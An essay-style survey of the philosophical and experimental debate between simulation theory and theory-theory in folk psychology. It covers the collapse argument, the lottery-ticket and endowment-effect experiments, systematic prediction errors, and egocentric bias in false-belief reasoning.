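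Wright suggests a looser criterion, based on how homing pigeons find their way. A theorist would first write a program that could guide a device home using the information available to a pigeon, and then investigate whether pigeons embody that program. The program's axioms need not correspond one-to-one to states of the pigeon's brain. But if the axioms need not correspond to anything in the pigeon, the program might be only weakly equivalent to it, and Quine's challenge applies again. Miller (1997) argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that Wright's proposal actually depends on the mirror constraint.

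### Heal's spare heart

The mirror constraint lets theory-theorists explain what it would mean to predict Maxi's behaviour with a tacit theory. For example, the predictor would need a part that corresponds to the principle that people keep a belief until they learn something that changes it. Every prediction that depends on this principle would involve that part, and all of them would go wrong if the part failed.

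But a simulation could have parts like this too. Davies points out that wherever two derivations in a psychological theory share an axiom, two simulations may share a mechanism. For example, a simulator's own memory keeps old information until something replaces it. If the simulator uses that memory to work out what Maxi still believes, the memory plays the same role as the principle. By the mirror constraint, the simulator then has tacit knowledge of that principle, and simulation is just one way of having a theory. Philosophers call this the threat of collapse.

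Heal illustrates the threat by imagining that you could disconnect your heart from your body, feed it pretend inputs and observe what it did. If someone told you that a friend had climbed three flights of stairs, you could give your heart the corresponding inputs and predict that your friend's heart would speed up to 120 beats a minute. All this might happen unconsciously, so that the number just came to mind.

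Suppose you predict how hearts behave by consulting a spare heart. A good theory of hearts would have axioms about a heart's size, layout and muscle resilience. Your spare heart has each of these features, and each one affects a whole group of your predictions. If disease weakened the muscle, the predictions that depended on its strength would all change together, exactly as they would if someone changed the corresponding axiom. Heal concludes that, on Evans and Davies's account, having a heart you can consult gives you a tacit theory of the heart. A spare mind would give you a tacit theory of minds in the same way.

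Heal accepts that the theory in a spare heart differs from ordinary tacit knowledge in two ways. It is bound to be true of other people's hearts if they are similar to the spare, and it is hard to see how you could forget part of it. But these differences seem to make the spare heart better than ordinary tacit knowledge, and they hardly show that the heart contains no theory.

One reply, which Robins attributes to Davies, Tony Stone and Christopher Peacocke, is that only systems of representations can have tacit knowledge. This may rule out tacit knowledge in a heart, whose muscle does not represent anything, but it does not obviously rule it out in simulated minds, because pretend beliefs and desires do represent things.

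Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft say instead that if Evans and Davies's account turns simulation into theory, we should reject the account. Goldman similarly thinks the contrast between simulation and theory is clear enough to count against any account that erases it. Robins answers that none of them offers an alternative, and that without Evans and Davies's account we would lose our best way of testing which of several tacit theories someone uses. This is a good reason to keep the mirror constraint as a test of structure, but it does not show that everything with the same structure works in the same way.

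The mirror constraint was never meant to capture the difference between a spare heart, which pumps, and a textbook on hearts, which contains sentences. Buller's definition of strong equivalence might miss this difference too, but Dawson's would capture it, because it also requires the two systems to share their basic operations.

Robins also accepts that simulation could be the best account of how people predict each other, even though it would then be a kind of theory-theory. The philosopher Bill Wringe argues that simulation would be the deeper explanation, because it would explain why people count as having a theory, while their having a theory would not explain why they simulate. Robins replies that any detailed account of the theory would have the same advantage over the bare claim that people have one. On either view, we still have to find out how people make their predictions, whatever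 we decide to call a theory.

### What the simulator imagines

Davies tries to prevent the collapse by looking at what a simulator imagines. Someone simulating Maxi might imagine "I believe that the chocolate is in the first cupboard" and go on to imagine "I intend to open the first cupboard". Both thoughts are about mental states. A mechanism that leads from one to the other could easily embody a psychological theory, because such a theory describes steps of this sort.

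But the simulator might instead imagine that the chocolate is in the first cupboard. This pretend belief is about chocolate, and the next thought may also be about the kitchen rather than anyone's mind. Davies argues that a mechanism connecting thoughts like these does not embody knowledge of psychology.

Robins describes a later example from Davies and Stone, in which Vincent knows that Yvonne believes "A or B" and "not B". He wants to know whether she believes A.

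1. Vincent starts with the facts about Yvonne's beliefs.
2. He thinks "A or B" and "not B" himself.
3. He concludes "A".
4. He predicts that Yvonne believes A.

The third step depends on the logical rule that if A or B is true, and B is false, then A is true. This rule is about the world, whereas a theory of psychology would need the rule that people who believe "A or B" and "not B" usually believe A. Vincent needs some psychology for the second and fourth steps, because he has to assume that Yvonne thinks as he does. Most simulation theorists allow that assumption.

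Heal replies that this does not stop the collapse, because Vincent's reasoning as a whole begins and ends with Yvonne's beliefs. His predictions about her may depend on the facts about her exactly as a psychological theory's predictions would, even though he reaches them by an ingenious route. Heal is right that the overall pattern of dependence does not reveal the route. But Davies's criterion applies to each part of a mechanism as well as to the whole, and the part that draws Vincent's conclusion would work the same way if he were thinking about the weather.

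Robins raises another objection, about desires. Suppose Yvonne wants to visit the zoo and will go if she believes that it is sunny. To predict what she will do, Vincent must keep track of whether she believes that it is sunny or only wants it to be. Robins infers that his simulation must contain information about mental states, but this doesn't quite follow. When Vincent decides whether to go to the zoo himself, he does not confuse what he believes with what he wants, even if he never thinks about his own mind. His beliefs and desires affect his decisions differently. Pretend beliefs and desires could differ in the same way without being labelled as beliefs or desires.

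However, desires cause a deeper problem for Davies. Ravenscroft (2003), in *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation*, argues that there is little risk of collapse when we simulate theoretical reasoning (about what is true), but a very great risk when we simulate practical reasoning (about what to do), if practical reasoning is Humean. On the Humean view, beliefs move people to act only in combination with desires. Ravenscroft finds the case for this view compelling.

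Maxi's decision shows why practical reasoning is harder to defend. No rule of logic leads from "the chocolate is in the first cupboard" to opening that cupboard. Maxi opens it because he also wants the chocolate. The obvious description of this step is the law of the practical syllogism, which belongs to folk psychology. Davies can describe Vincent's step with a rule of logic instead, but he has no such alternative for Maxi's.

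Davies can still insist that the simulator's pretend states are about chocolate and cupboards, so the mechanism connecting them is not a theory about minds. There is good reason to agree, because any creature that acts on beliefs and desires has a mechanism that fits the practical syllogism. If that were enough for tacit knowledge of psychology, every such creature would have it, even one that never predicted what anyone else would do. But this defence depends entirely on what the simulator's thoughts are about. The distinction between simulation and tacit theory is therefore less secure for predicting a decision, which the false-belief task requires, than for predicting an inference.

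In *The Necessity and Impossibility of Simulation* (1994), Josef Perner accepts Davies's distinction but thinks that it limits what simulation can do. He separates simulating the content of someone's thoughts from simulating their attitude to it. To predict a chess opponent's move, you can study the board and decide what you would play in their position. You need only the content of their thoughts, which you can work out from the rules of chess and your own skill. But if you simulate Smith by imagining that Dewey won the election, nothing in what you imagine shows whether Smith believes this, knows it or is just pretending. Perner argues that you must decide this beforehand, using a theory of how these states differ.

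Perner supports the point with an experiment on 30 children aged from four years eight months to five years five months. In the story, John puts some chocolates on the top shelf, and someone moves them to the bottom shelf while he is away. When asked where John would say the chocolates were, 70% of the children answered correctly, but only 33% were correct about whether he would say he knew where they were. Thirteen children got the first question right and the second wrong, while two did the opposite.

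Perner argues that a child who imagined being John should find both questions easy, because John is as sure that he knows where the chocolates are as he is that they are on the top shelf. Davies had criticised an earlier version of the experiment because its two questions differed too much in form. The new version largely corrects this. But Davies also noted that nobody can know something false, so children may say that John doesn't know because they are thinking about what knowledge is, even if they simulated his belief about the shelf. The experiment is good evidence that these children did not answer the second question by simulation alone, but it doesn't show how they answered the first.

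### Sentences and laws

A theory-theorist could avoid the collapse by defining "theory" more strictly. If a theory must consist of something like sentences, a spare heart does not contain one, and neither does a spare mind that works only by going through the same processes as the person it models. Goldman prefers a related requirement, that theory-theorists must say people use information about causal laws.

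The sentence requirement has the advantage of concerning the inside of the mechanism, where the difference ought to be. But Heal points out that we would need to define exactly what counts as sentence-like, and that the brain would have to either clearly meet that definition or clearly fail it. Diagrams, maps and scale models can all store information, and it isn't obvious which of them should count as theories. The brain might also be, in Heal's words, "a great connectionist tangle", a network in which no part corresponds neatly to a sentence or to anything else we recognise.

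The strict definition also makes simulation theory harder to defend by elimination. Stich and Nichols note that many arguments for simulation are really arguments against theory-theory, which work only if there is no third option. Suppose a neural network predicts people using psychological information stored in its connection strengths, without containing sentences or using its own decision-making. Under the strict definition, it would refute theory-theory without supporting simulation theory. Stich and Nichols's broad definition of "theory" covers this case, but the broader the definition, the more easily a simulation fits it too.

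### Abilities instead of mechanisms

Heal's own solution is to treat the dispute as one about how people's abilities are related, rather than about mechanisms. Heal holds that the ability to think about other people's thoughts extends the ability to think about the subject matter of those thoughts. If so, the collapse argument cannot reduce simulation theory to theory-theory. Theory-theory requires the two abilities to be separate, and an ability that extends another is not separate from it, however we define tacit knowledge.

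Heal compares this with thinking about possibilities. When you wonder what would happen if it rained, you use the same understanding of rain that you use when it is raining. Heal argues that even if scientists found different parts of the brain active in the two cases, this could not show that you had separate theories of actual and possible rain, because that idea makes no sense. Similarly, discoveries about brain regions would not directly refute the claim that understanding Maxi's thoughts about chocolate extends your understanding of chocolate.

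This preserves a real disagreement and fits how people talk about understanding each other, but it no longer tells us how anyone produces a prediction. Two people might have the same abilities, related in the same way, but use different processes to exercise them. Heal allows that experiments on children and on adults' mistakes could indirectly support or undermine the claim, but even if they confirmed it, that alone would not identify the mechanism.

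Heal also points out, more usefully for comparing mechanisms, that the collapse argument assumes there is a theory which people could know and which gives the same detailed predictions as a simulation. Such a theory is easy to imagine for hearts, but a theory of minds would have to solve Heal's problem of how people pick out the relevant facts. If no such theory exists, the simulation has nothing to mirror and the collapse argument fails. Heal does not claim to have proved that there is no such theory, but theory-theorists can't assume there is one just because people make successful predictions, since simulation would explain that success too.

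### Where the information is stored

Stich and Nichols propose a test based on location. They credit Fodor with observing that a person's decision-making system might itself use a tacit theory of decisions. Someone who used that system to simulate another person would then be using a theory and a simulation at once.

Stich and Nichols would count it as a victory for simulation theory if the information people use to predict others were stored in their own decision-making system, which the two call the Practical Reasoning System. They admit that this is a slightly odd way to settle the matter. On their view, theory-theory is right only if the information is stored "somewhere other than in the Practical Reasoning System", whatever its format.

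Heal objects that this makes the answer depend on a trivial difference, and doubts that anything central to the philosophy of mind could depend on it. You would be simulating people if you predicted them by disconnecting part of your own mind, but using a theory if you predicted them with an exact copy of that part kept just for the purpose, even though the two work identically. Davies similarly observes that theory-theorists might have to claim we have two copies of the same theory, one for our own decisions and one for other people's.

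Stich and Nichols's test is a strange definition of "theory", but whether there is one copy or two is a good question about mechanism. Damage to a single copy should affect both a person's own decisions and their predictions of others, whereas if there are two copies, either could fail without the other. Researchers can look for this difference, even if it is not the one philosophers originally had in mind.

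Suppose Anna used to finish every bad film because she had paid for the ticket, and has trained herself to walk out. If she uses one mechanism both to make her own decisions and to predict other people's, she should now tend to expect others to walk out too, unless she remembers to allow for the difference. If she has a separate copy for prediction, she could go on expecting them to stay. But her training may also have taught her something about how people in general treat money they have already spent, and she might have used that to update the second copy. A change she did not know about, such as one caused by a brain injury, would be better evidence of whether she has one copy or two. Even then, an injury that affected both her decisions and her predictions might have damaged two neighbouring copies at once.

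## Wrong predictions as evidence: the lottery-ticket experiments and after

If people predict others with their own decision-making system, any quirk in that system should also affect their predictions, even if they have never noticed it. Nobody needs to wait for a brain injury to test this, because healthy people have plenty of quirks that they know nothing about. In 1992, Stich and Nichols used some of them to argue against simulation theory. With its assumptions written out, their argument is:

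1. Someone who simulates another person will reproduce a quirk of the human mind without knowing about it, provided that they share the quirk and start from the right pretend beliefs and desires.
2. Someone who uses a theory will make a wrong prediction if the theory leaves the quirk out.
3. People often make wrong predictions about behaviour that depends on a quirk they don't know about.
4. These people share the quirk, and they can easily imagine the situation.
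5. They are therefore not simulating. Since a theory is the only serious alternative, they must be using one.

Steps 1 and 2 state that predictions are cognitively penetrable if they come from a theory but not if they come from a simulation. Step 4 rules out the two ways in which a simulation can fail, and most of the later dispute is about whether Step 4 is true.

According to the psychologist Rebecca Saxe's *Against simulation* (2005), this was the first use of the argument from error against simulation theory. The idea behind the argument goes back at least to the nineteenth century, when Hermann von Helmholtz thought that illusions were especially useful for finding out how normal perception works.

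### Identical garments and discredited beliefs

In one of Stich and Nichols's examples, a well-dressed man in a shopping centre asks passers-by to judge the quality of identical nightgowns or tights, and lets them keep the item they select. Most people who hear about this expect that they would see no difference and pick one at random. In the actual experiment, people strongly preferred the items on the right. When the researchers asked whether position had influenced them, nearly all denied it, and many seemed annoyed or worried about the experimenter's sanity.

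Another example concerns beliefs that outlast the evidence for them. The psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues told volunteers that they were unusually good at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, and later explained that the test results were bogus. Both the volunteers and people who had only watched the experiment went on believing that the volunteers were talented. Most people expect the opposite, including a generation of social psychologists who had deceived their volunteers and assumed that a short explanation afterwards would undo the effect. When Stich and Nichols described the experiment to their students and asked what the volunteers would say, the students were wrong more often than right.

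A theory-theorist can easily explain both mistakes, because everyday ideas about the mind don't include people's tendency to favour items on the right or to keep believing things that have been discredited. But a theory-theorist could explain almost any mistake this way, by supposing that a rule is missing or false. The examples favour theory-theory only if simulators would have been less likely to make the same mistakes.

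### Langer's lottery tickets

The example researchers have discussed most comes from a 1975 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer. A few days before the Super Bowl, she sold $1 tickets for a football pool at an insurance agency. She let some buyers choose their ticket and assigned tickets to the others. The day before the game, she offered to buy the tickets back and asked the owners to name a price. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who had not. Langer called this an illusion of control, because choosing a ticket does not improve its chances of winning.

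Stich asked several large classes of undergraduates to predict what they would do in each case. Almost nobody predicted the gap, and almost everyone was surprised to hear about it.

Harris and Goldman objected that Stich and Nichols had given the students the wrong inputs. Each of Langer's buyers had experienced only one way of getting a ticket, and had then owned it for several days. The students heard about both ways together and had to predict the price a minute or two later. Harris made a similar point about the suicide notes. The volunteers had believed in their talent before they learned that the results were bogus, whereas someone who reads about the experiment knows this from the start and never forms the belief.

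Some invented numbers show how much this objection weakens the argument. Suppose that people who use a theory fail to predict the gap 90% of the time, and people who simulate with the right inputs fail 10% of the time. A failure is then nine times as likely from a theorist as from a simulator. But if simulators have the wrong inputs half the time, and then fail as often as theorists, they fail 50% of the time overall (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), and a failure is only 1.8 times as likely from a theorist.

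Stich and Nichols accepted that the objection was reasonable, but said simulation theorists should state in advance which features of a situation the predictor has to match. Pretend inputs always differ from real ones in some way, so a defender could otherwise blame any failure on the difference. Stich and Nichols said simulation theorists should also explain why people's everyday predictions are usually right, even though those depend on imperfect inputs too.

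Stich and Nichols also presented the suicide-note story to a handful of students in two stages, as Harris's objection suggested, and most still gave the wrong answer. They cited a 1973 experiment by Günter Bierbrauer as better evidence. It concerned Stanley Milgram's study, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks. Bierbrauer's observers watched a word-for-word re-enactment of one volunteer obeying to the end, but they still greatly underestimated how many others would obey, even when they had played the part of a volunteer.

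### Thirty sellers and seventy-seven observers

Nichols and colleagues designed their 1996 experiment to meet the objection about inputs. They first checked whether Langer's effect depended on the delay of several days. The experimenter met 30 people one at a time and told them that they would judge whether 15 sentences were grammatical and, as a reward, enter a lottery with a $30 prize. The experimenter handed a ticket to 15 of them and let the other 15 pick one of three. After the grammar task, which took about five minutes, the experimenter said that more people than planned might have to take part, and asked each person what they would sell their ticket for. The people who had picked their ticket again asked for more, even without the delay.

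The researchers then made two tapes of an accomplice going through the same procedure. The tapes differed only in the first two minutes, when the accomplice either received a ticket or chose one. Of 77 observers, 38 watched the tape with the choice and 39 watched the other, so no observer could compare the two conditions. The observers filled in the same answer sheet as the sellers, predicting the accomplice's answers to the grammar questions and the price.

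Several observers gave absurdly high prices, so the researchers also analysed the results without any prediction above $15.

| | Chose a ticket | Received a ticket | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langer's sellers | $8.67 | $1.96 | $6.71 |
| Sellers in the 1996 experiment | $6.29 | $1.60 | $4.69 |
| Observers, all predictions | $7.82 | $9.37 | −$1.55 |
| Observers, without predictions above $15 | $4.62 | $3.47 | $1.15 |

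The gap between the sellers was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but neither gap between the observers was. Nichols and colleagues argued that simulation theorists could not explain this. The observers came from the same population as the sellers, so they should have had the same quirk. They had watched the whole procedure, and those the researchers interviewed afterwards all correctly remembered whether the accomplice had chosen the ticket. The observers also predicted 84% of the grammar answers correctly, which suggests they were paying attention.

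### What a non-significant difference can show

A non-significant gap is one that chance could easily have produced even if there were no real difference, but it does not show that there is no difference. Without the extreme answers, the observers' gap was in the right direction and about a quarter as large as the sellers'. Some observers may therefore have expected the effect, or all of them may have expected a weak one.

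To see how uncertain the result could be, suppose that about 35 predictions remained in each group and that their standard deviation was $4. The standard error of the gap would be

4 × √(1/35 + 1/35) ≈ $0.96,

and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −$0.76 to $3.06. That would be compatible with no expected effect at all and with one more than half as large as the real one, but not with one of $4.69.

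However, the real effect is also uncertain, because it comes from only 15 sellers in each group. If p was only just below 0.05, the 95% interval for the sellers' gap would run from almost nothing to about $9.40. The argument depends on the difference between the sellers' gap and the observers' gap, which is $3.54 without the extreme answers. On these assumptions, the interval for that difference would be roughly −$1.50 to $8.50, which includes zero, so the observers might have been right. Showing that the groups differ requires comparing the two gaps directly, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other are not enough.

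The complete set of predictions looks better for Nichols and colleagues, because its gap is in the wrong direction. But a few wild guesses can easily move an average by a dollar or two, which is why the researchers removed them. The averages without those guesses also give some support to Nichols and colleagues' view. The midpoint of the sellers' two averages is $3.95, and the midpoint of the observers' is $4.05. The observers apparently had a good idea of what people would ask for a ticket in general, but misjudged mainly the effect of choosing it. We would expect this error from someone whose theory left out that effect, although the closeness of the two midpoints depends on where the researchers set the limit for extreme answers.

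### Attempts to reproduce the effect

Shortly before the 1996 experiment was published, Anton Kühberger, Josef Perner and two colleagues reported in *Choice or No Choice* (1995) that they could not reproduce the sellers' gap in four experiments run under the conditions that Nichols and colleagues had used. They concluded that the effect depends on an unknown combination of factors, and that it is hard to judge the accuracy of simulation against an effect that nobody understands or can reliably produce.

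In *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) replied that related effects were well established. In one experiment, people were told which of two marbles stood for an attractive prize, and they put both into a can. Those who then drew a marble without looking felt more able to influence its colour than those for whom the experimenter drew one. Nichols and colleagues also suggested a cultural explanation, since Kühberger's volunteers were presumably Austrian and there is some evidence that Americans are especially likely to hold individuals responsible for outcomes.

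Their main reply was that the argument does not require the effect to be easy to reproduce. Kühberger and colleagues had suggested that the effect might depend on how personal the meeting was, on the task that filled the time, or on whether people started from some figure and adjusted it. The tapes showed all of this. If some subtle feature of the procedure made sellers value a chosen ticket more, the observers had seen it too, and if they were simulating, they should have responded to it even if they did not notice it. People often predict each other from subtle cues without noticing them, for example when judging whether a driver will let them into a line of traffic.

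This works only if the procedure caused the sellers' gap. If the gap arose by chance from which 15 people were in each group, no tape could have conveyed it and no simulator could have reproduced it. Observers who predicted no gap would then have been right about people in general. Nichols and colleagues agree that the observers' answers would not count against simulation if there were no Langer effect. The four failures make this possibility hard to dismiss, since the 1996 result was small and only the second success with this kind of lottery.

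Nichols and colleagues had better evidence from an experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler on the endowment effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. Students examined a mug with their university's logo, and about half of them imagined owning it and predicted the lowest sum they would accept for it. All the students then received a mug and stated the lowest sum they would actually accept. In one group, the students who had made a prediction expected to accept $3.73 on average but then asked for $5.40. Those who had made no prediction asked for $6.46.

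These students were predicting their own behaviour a few minutes ahead, so a difference between two minds can't explain the mistake. The inputs also look simple, since the students had the mug in front of them and only had to pretend it was theirs. But imagining you own a mug may not make you feel attached to it. If that attachment causes the endowment effect, the students could have been simulating with an incomplete input. Nichols and colleagues answer that if people can't even pretend to own a mug, it is a mystery how simulation could succeed as often as everyday prediction does. Their answer has some force, though many everyday decisions may not depend on feelings that are hard to imagine.

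The example of the identical garments has not held up well. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found that people prefer the item on the right only when the items are in a particular spatial arrangement. They also found that people can predict the preference correctly if they have enough information to imagine the situation, as Harris's objection would lead us to expect. This removes a supposed failure of simulation, but it doesn't show that the successful predictors were simulating, because people might also apply a theory better to a situation they can picture clearly.

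### Knowledge that can change a simulation

Heal objected to the idea of cognitive penetrability itself. As Stich and Nichols (1997) explain in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Heal divided the claim that simulations are impenetrable into two parts. Heal thinks simulation theorists must accept the first part, that ignorance about the mind does no harm to a simulation that has the right inputs and runs smoothly. Heal rejects the second, that false beliefs about what someone will do can't affect a prediction made by simulation.

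Suppose you simulate a friend's decision about a job offer and conclude that she will turn it down. You also believe, wrongly, that someone who knows her very well expects her to accept. You might then discard the result of your simulation and predict that she'll accept. Your prediction would depend on what you believed about her, even though you had simulated her decision.

Stich and Nichols conceded that evidence of penetrability is not decisive against simulation. But this does little to explain the experiments, because the observers of the lottery had no false information about the accomplice that could have overridden a simulation. They did not know about Langer's effect, but Heal agrees that ignorance of this kind should not make a simulation less accurate.

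Heal therefore also relies on limiting simulation to rational steps between thoughts. Having picked a ticket is no good reason to want more for it, so a simulator would be no better than a theorist at predicting Langer's sellers. The observers' failure would then not count against simulation. Stich and Nichols call the restriction unprincipled. It also means that people must predict irrational behaviour by some other method, which could well be a theory.

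### Errors in a consistent direction

Saxe moved the argument from whether people make mistakes to the kind of mistakes they make. In one example, someone rides an inner tube down a spiral waterslide that ends a foot above the pool. Many people think the tube will keep curving as it falls, as though it had stored up the curving motion, and almost nobody thinks it will curve the other way. If they tested a scale model instead, they might release the tube carelessly or misjudge where it landed, but their errors would fall evenly on both sides of the right answer. Saxe infers that errors in one direction are a sign of a false theory.

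This holds only if the model is a good one. If the model slide is rougher than the real one, the tube will always be too slow and land short. A simulation can therefore produce errors in one direction if its inputs are consistently wrong, or if the simulator's mind consistently differs from the other person's. Saxe accepts that wrong inputs explain some errors, such as assuming that others know what we know, but for the rest asks simulation theorists to explain why the inputs would be wrong in just that way.

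Saxe's main example is a study of four-year-olds that Ted Ruffman published in 1996. A child and an adult look at two dishes, a round one with red and green beads and a square one with only yellow beads. Both watch someone move a bead from the round dish into a bag, keeping it covered. The child knows that the bead is green, but the adult does not. The experimenter asks the child what colour the adult thinks it is.

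| How the child might find the answer | What the child should say |
|---|---|
| By simulating the adult correctly | The adult doesn't know, or thinks it is red or green |
| By simulating the adult without setting aside the child's own knowledge | Green |
| By guessing | Any of the three colours |
| By a rule that people who don't know something get it wrong | Red |

The children overwhelmingly said red, and none said yellow. Saxe concludes that they used the rule in the last row. But they must have used more than that rule, because yellow would also have been wrong. They evidently understood that the adult had seen which dish the bead came from, so they combined a correct idea about what the adult could work out with a false one about ignorance.

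In 1992, Stich and Nichols had used another consistent error, found in experiments by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues. In one experiment, two children faced each other with a closed box on the table between them. One child looked into the box or heard from the experimenter what was in it. Most three-year-olds said that the other child did not know what was inside, even when they agreed that the other child had looked. They rarely made this mistake about themselves.

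In another experiment, a child and a second person saw that a container held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter moved one into a bag out of sight and told them so. Four-year-olds could work out that the bag held a chocolate nut, but most denied that the other person knew this unless that person had seen the transfer. Six-year-olds mostly answered correctly. The four-year-olds seem to have had all the inputs needed for a simulation, because children of that age understand that people learn from seeing and from being told. Stich and Nichols concluded that the children could draw the inference but had not yet learned that other people can gain knowledge by inference.

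If these results are sound, they are harder for simulation theorists to explain than the lottery-ticket results, because the children had just drawn the same inference themselves. But several critics pointed out serious problems with the experiments, and in 1995 Stich and Nichols decided not to rely heavily on them until researchers had done more work.

The results also fit badly with another of Saxe's examples. In a study by Jean Burr and Barbara Hofer, one puppet could see a cup of water but had its hands stuck in its back pockets, and another could touch the cup but was blindfolded. Three-year-olds performed at chance when asked which puppet could tell whether the water was warm. Saxe suggests that they think any contact with an object reveals everything about it. If so, three-year-olds should also say that someone who has looked into a box knows what is inside, but most of Wimmer's denied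 it. The two groups may have understood the questions differently, but inferring a child's theory from errors on a single task is still risky. Children who were guessing would also perform at chance.

Adults' errors are consistent too, but their direction depends on the topic. People usually overestimate how rational others are, which is why Milgram's results were so shocking, but they can also be too cynical. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how responsible they were for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. According to Saxe, people took about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but expected their spouse to claim the credit and avoid the blame. Students who did not know the couples expected an even stronger bias. Saxe argues that such predictions match people's general beliefs about when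 others are selfish and when they are reasonable, so the predictions probably come from those beliefs.

### Replies to Saxe

Saxe's article soon drew three short replies in the same journal, from Gordon in *Simulation and systematic errors in prediction* (2005), from Goldman and Natalie Sebanz, and from Jason Mitchell. Saxe answered Mitchell in the one-page *Hybrid vigour* (2005). The original article had already described a hybrid account, in which people can simulate each other but use a theory to choose the inputs and to correct for differences between their own reasoning and other people's. A false theory would then produce consistent errors even when people were partly relying on simulation. Saxe thinks this account could explain all the evidence, but it would lose the simplicity that made simulation attractive. The argument is therefore aimed at "pure" simulation, in which people use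 their minds as a model with no idea how the model works. Few philosophers who defend simulation hold this view, though Saxe found it among neuroscientists.

The most detailed reply came eleven years later, in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* (Short and Riggs, 2016). Short and Riggs thought simulation theorists had still not answered Saxe properly, and that this was one reason so many researchers had turned to hybrid accounts. They argue that people often fail to simulate the biases of others because they do not share their emotions. In Milgram's study, 26 of the 40 volunteers gave the strongest shock, but when Milgram described the procedure to 14 psychology students, none expected more than 3% of people to go that far. The students were calm and had time to reflect, while many of the volunteers were under extreme stress, with a man in a white coat telling them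 to continue. Even if the students had the same tendency to obey, nothing in their situation would have triggered it. Short and Riggs add that someone who thinks a problem through slowly may also fail to predict a person who decides quickly and by intuition.

This is a plausible explanation for Milgram's study, and it might also apply to the mugs. It works much less well for the married couples. Both spouses were judging the same marriage and answering the same questions, so there is no obvious difference in emotion. Short and Riggs admit that the difference is harder to find here, but they think the couples' real bias came from memory. People remember their own actions more easily than other people's, so they claim too much responsibility for bad events as well as good ones, and their spouses failed to simulate this. But the spouses had the same kind of memory and had just used it to answer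 for themselves. When Kruger and Gilovich asked the students to explain their predictions, 83% said, for at least one kind of event, that people would want to make themselves look good. That sounds like a theory, but it is not conclusive, because the students may have been wrong about how they made their predictions, just as the shoppers were wrong about why they chose the garment on the right.

Short and Riggs explain the children's mistake about the beads differently (they describe the same study with a doll and sweets). They suppose the child starts out knowing that the bead came from the round dish, so it is red or green, and that it is in fact green. To simulate the adult, the child has to ignore the bead's actual colour, which leaves red and green as possibilities. But a young child may not be able to suppress a fact selectively. Having just suppressed "green", the child can't give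 it as an answer either, and says "red". On this account, children stop making the mistake when they gain better control over what they suppress, whereas on Saxe's account they stop when they give up a false rule.

Both accounts predict "red" and exclude "yellow", so the bead study cannot decide between them. A better test might measure how well the same children suppress an answer in a game that has nothing to do with minds. If Short and Riggs are right, the children who are bad at this should be the ones who say "red". Even that result would not rule out a role for theory, because the child must first work out which fact the adult doesn't know, and may need a rule about seeing and knowing to do this.

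### Accurate predictions and the retraction of 2003

In their 2003 book *Mindreading*, Nichols and Stich partly withdrew the argument they had introduced. They now thought that people often fail to predict perceptual illusions and biased decisions, but are much better at predicting which conclusions someone will draw from evidence. According to Saxe, who quotes the book, they decided that the argument supports "a strong initial presumption" that accurate predictions come from simulation and inaccurate ones do not.

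On this version, people can use different mechanisms for different tasks. You might simulate Sven's inference that Maria likes pasta but use a theory to predict what price he would ask for a lottery ticket.

Saxe rejects the half of the presumption about accurate predictions. A theory can contain shortcuts that are false in general, which people keep because they are quick and nearly always give the right answer. The people who think that the inner tube will follow a curve still correctly predict how apples fall and bicycles swerve. Similarly, someone using the rule that people draw sensible conclusions from their beliefs would predict Sven's answer correctly unless he reasoned badly.

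Saxe is right about this. Nichols and Stich infer simulation from accurate predictions, which would be safe only if theories were usually inaccurate about the behaviour in question. But a theory that people have used and corrected all their lives should be most accurate about the behaviour they see most often.

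## When the same error has two possible causes

Mistakes that a simulator should make support simulation theory better than accurate predictions do. The most familiar is projection, a failure to set aside one's own knowledge, tastes or feelings. *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* explains that projection biases predictions towards the predictor's own point of view, which psychologists call egocentric bias.

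Projection is very common. It supports simulation theory, however, only if people who used a theory or statistics would be less likely to project.

### Vicki's violin

The psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom gave adults a harder version of Maxi's story. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four in different colours, and goes out. Her sister moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four, so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Some participants read that the violin was now in the red container, while others read only that it was in "another container". All of them then estimated the chance that Vicki would look in each container.

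Vicki knows nothing about the move in either version, so both groups should have given the same answers. But participants who knew that the violin was in the red container thought Vicki was more likely to look there than the other group did. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) concludes that a sensitive enough measure can detect in adults some of the same trouble with false beliefs that young children have.

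The effect is smaller than it first seemed. *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* (Farrar and Ostojić, 2018) reports that four other studies reproduced it with the same story, but that two researchers who then ran the experiment seven times found a significant effect in only three of the runs. Across all seven, knowing the violin's location raised the estimate by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study.

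Farrar and Ostojić ran three more experiments with a total of 1,308 people. The character who came back to look for a ball was a white European like the participants, a West African or a dog. In the first experiment, participants who knew where the ball was gave an average chance of 39% that the character would look in that container, and the others gave 27%. Some may have thought the dog could smell the ball, so the researchers changed the story in the later experiments to rule this out. The combined data from all three experiments showed the bias for every character, and it was about as large for the dog as for the European.

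The bias therefore seems real, but a theorist could show it too. Someone who predicts Vicki's behaviour from laws about belief and desire still has to work out what she believes, and their own knowledge could affect that step. The results for the dog make this more plausible. People regard dogs as very different from themselves, so it would be odd for them to simulate one or to apply a rule that others think as they do. Perhaps people find it hard to ignore a fact they know, whichever method they use.

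How hard it is to leave one's own point of view can also depend on what someone has just been doing. In *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* (Samuel, Cole and colleagues, 2025), 34 people had to find a number on a screen as a character sitting to one side would see it, for example to tell a 6 from a 9. They pressed a button to show where it was, either from their own position or from the character's. People who began with their own position were about 0.2 seconds faster with it than with the character's, but those who began with the character's position showed no such advantage. The advantage doesn't require anyone to believe that the character saw what they saw, so it more likely comes from the difficulty of switching between viewpoints.

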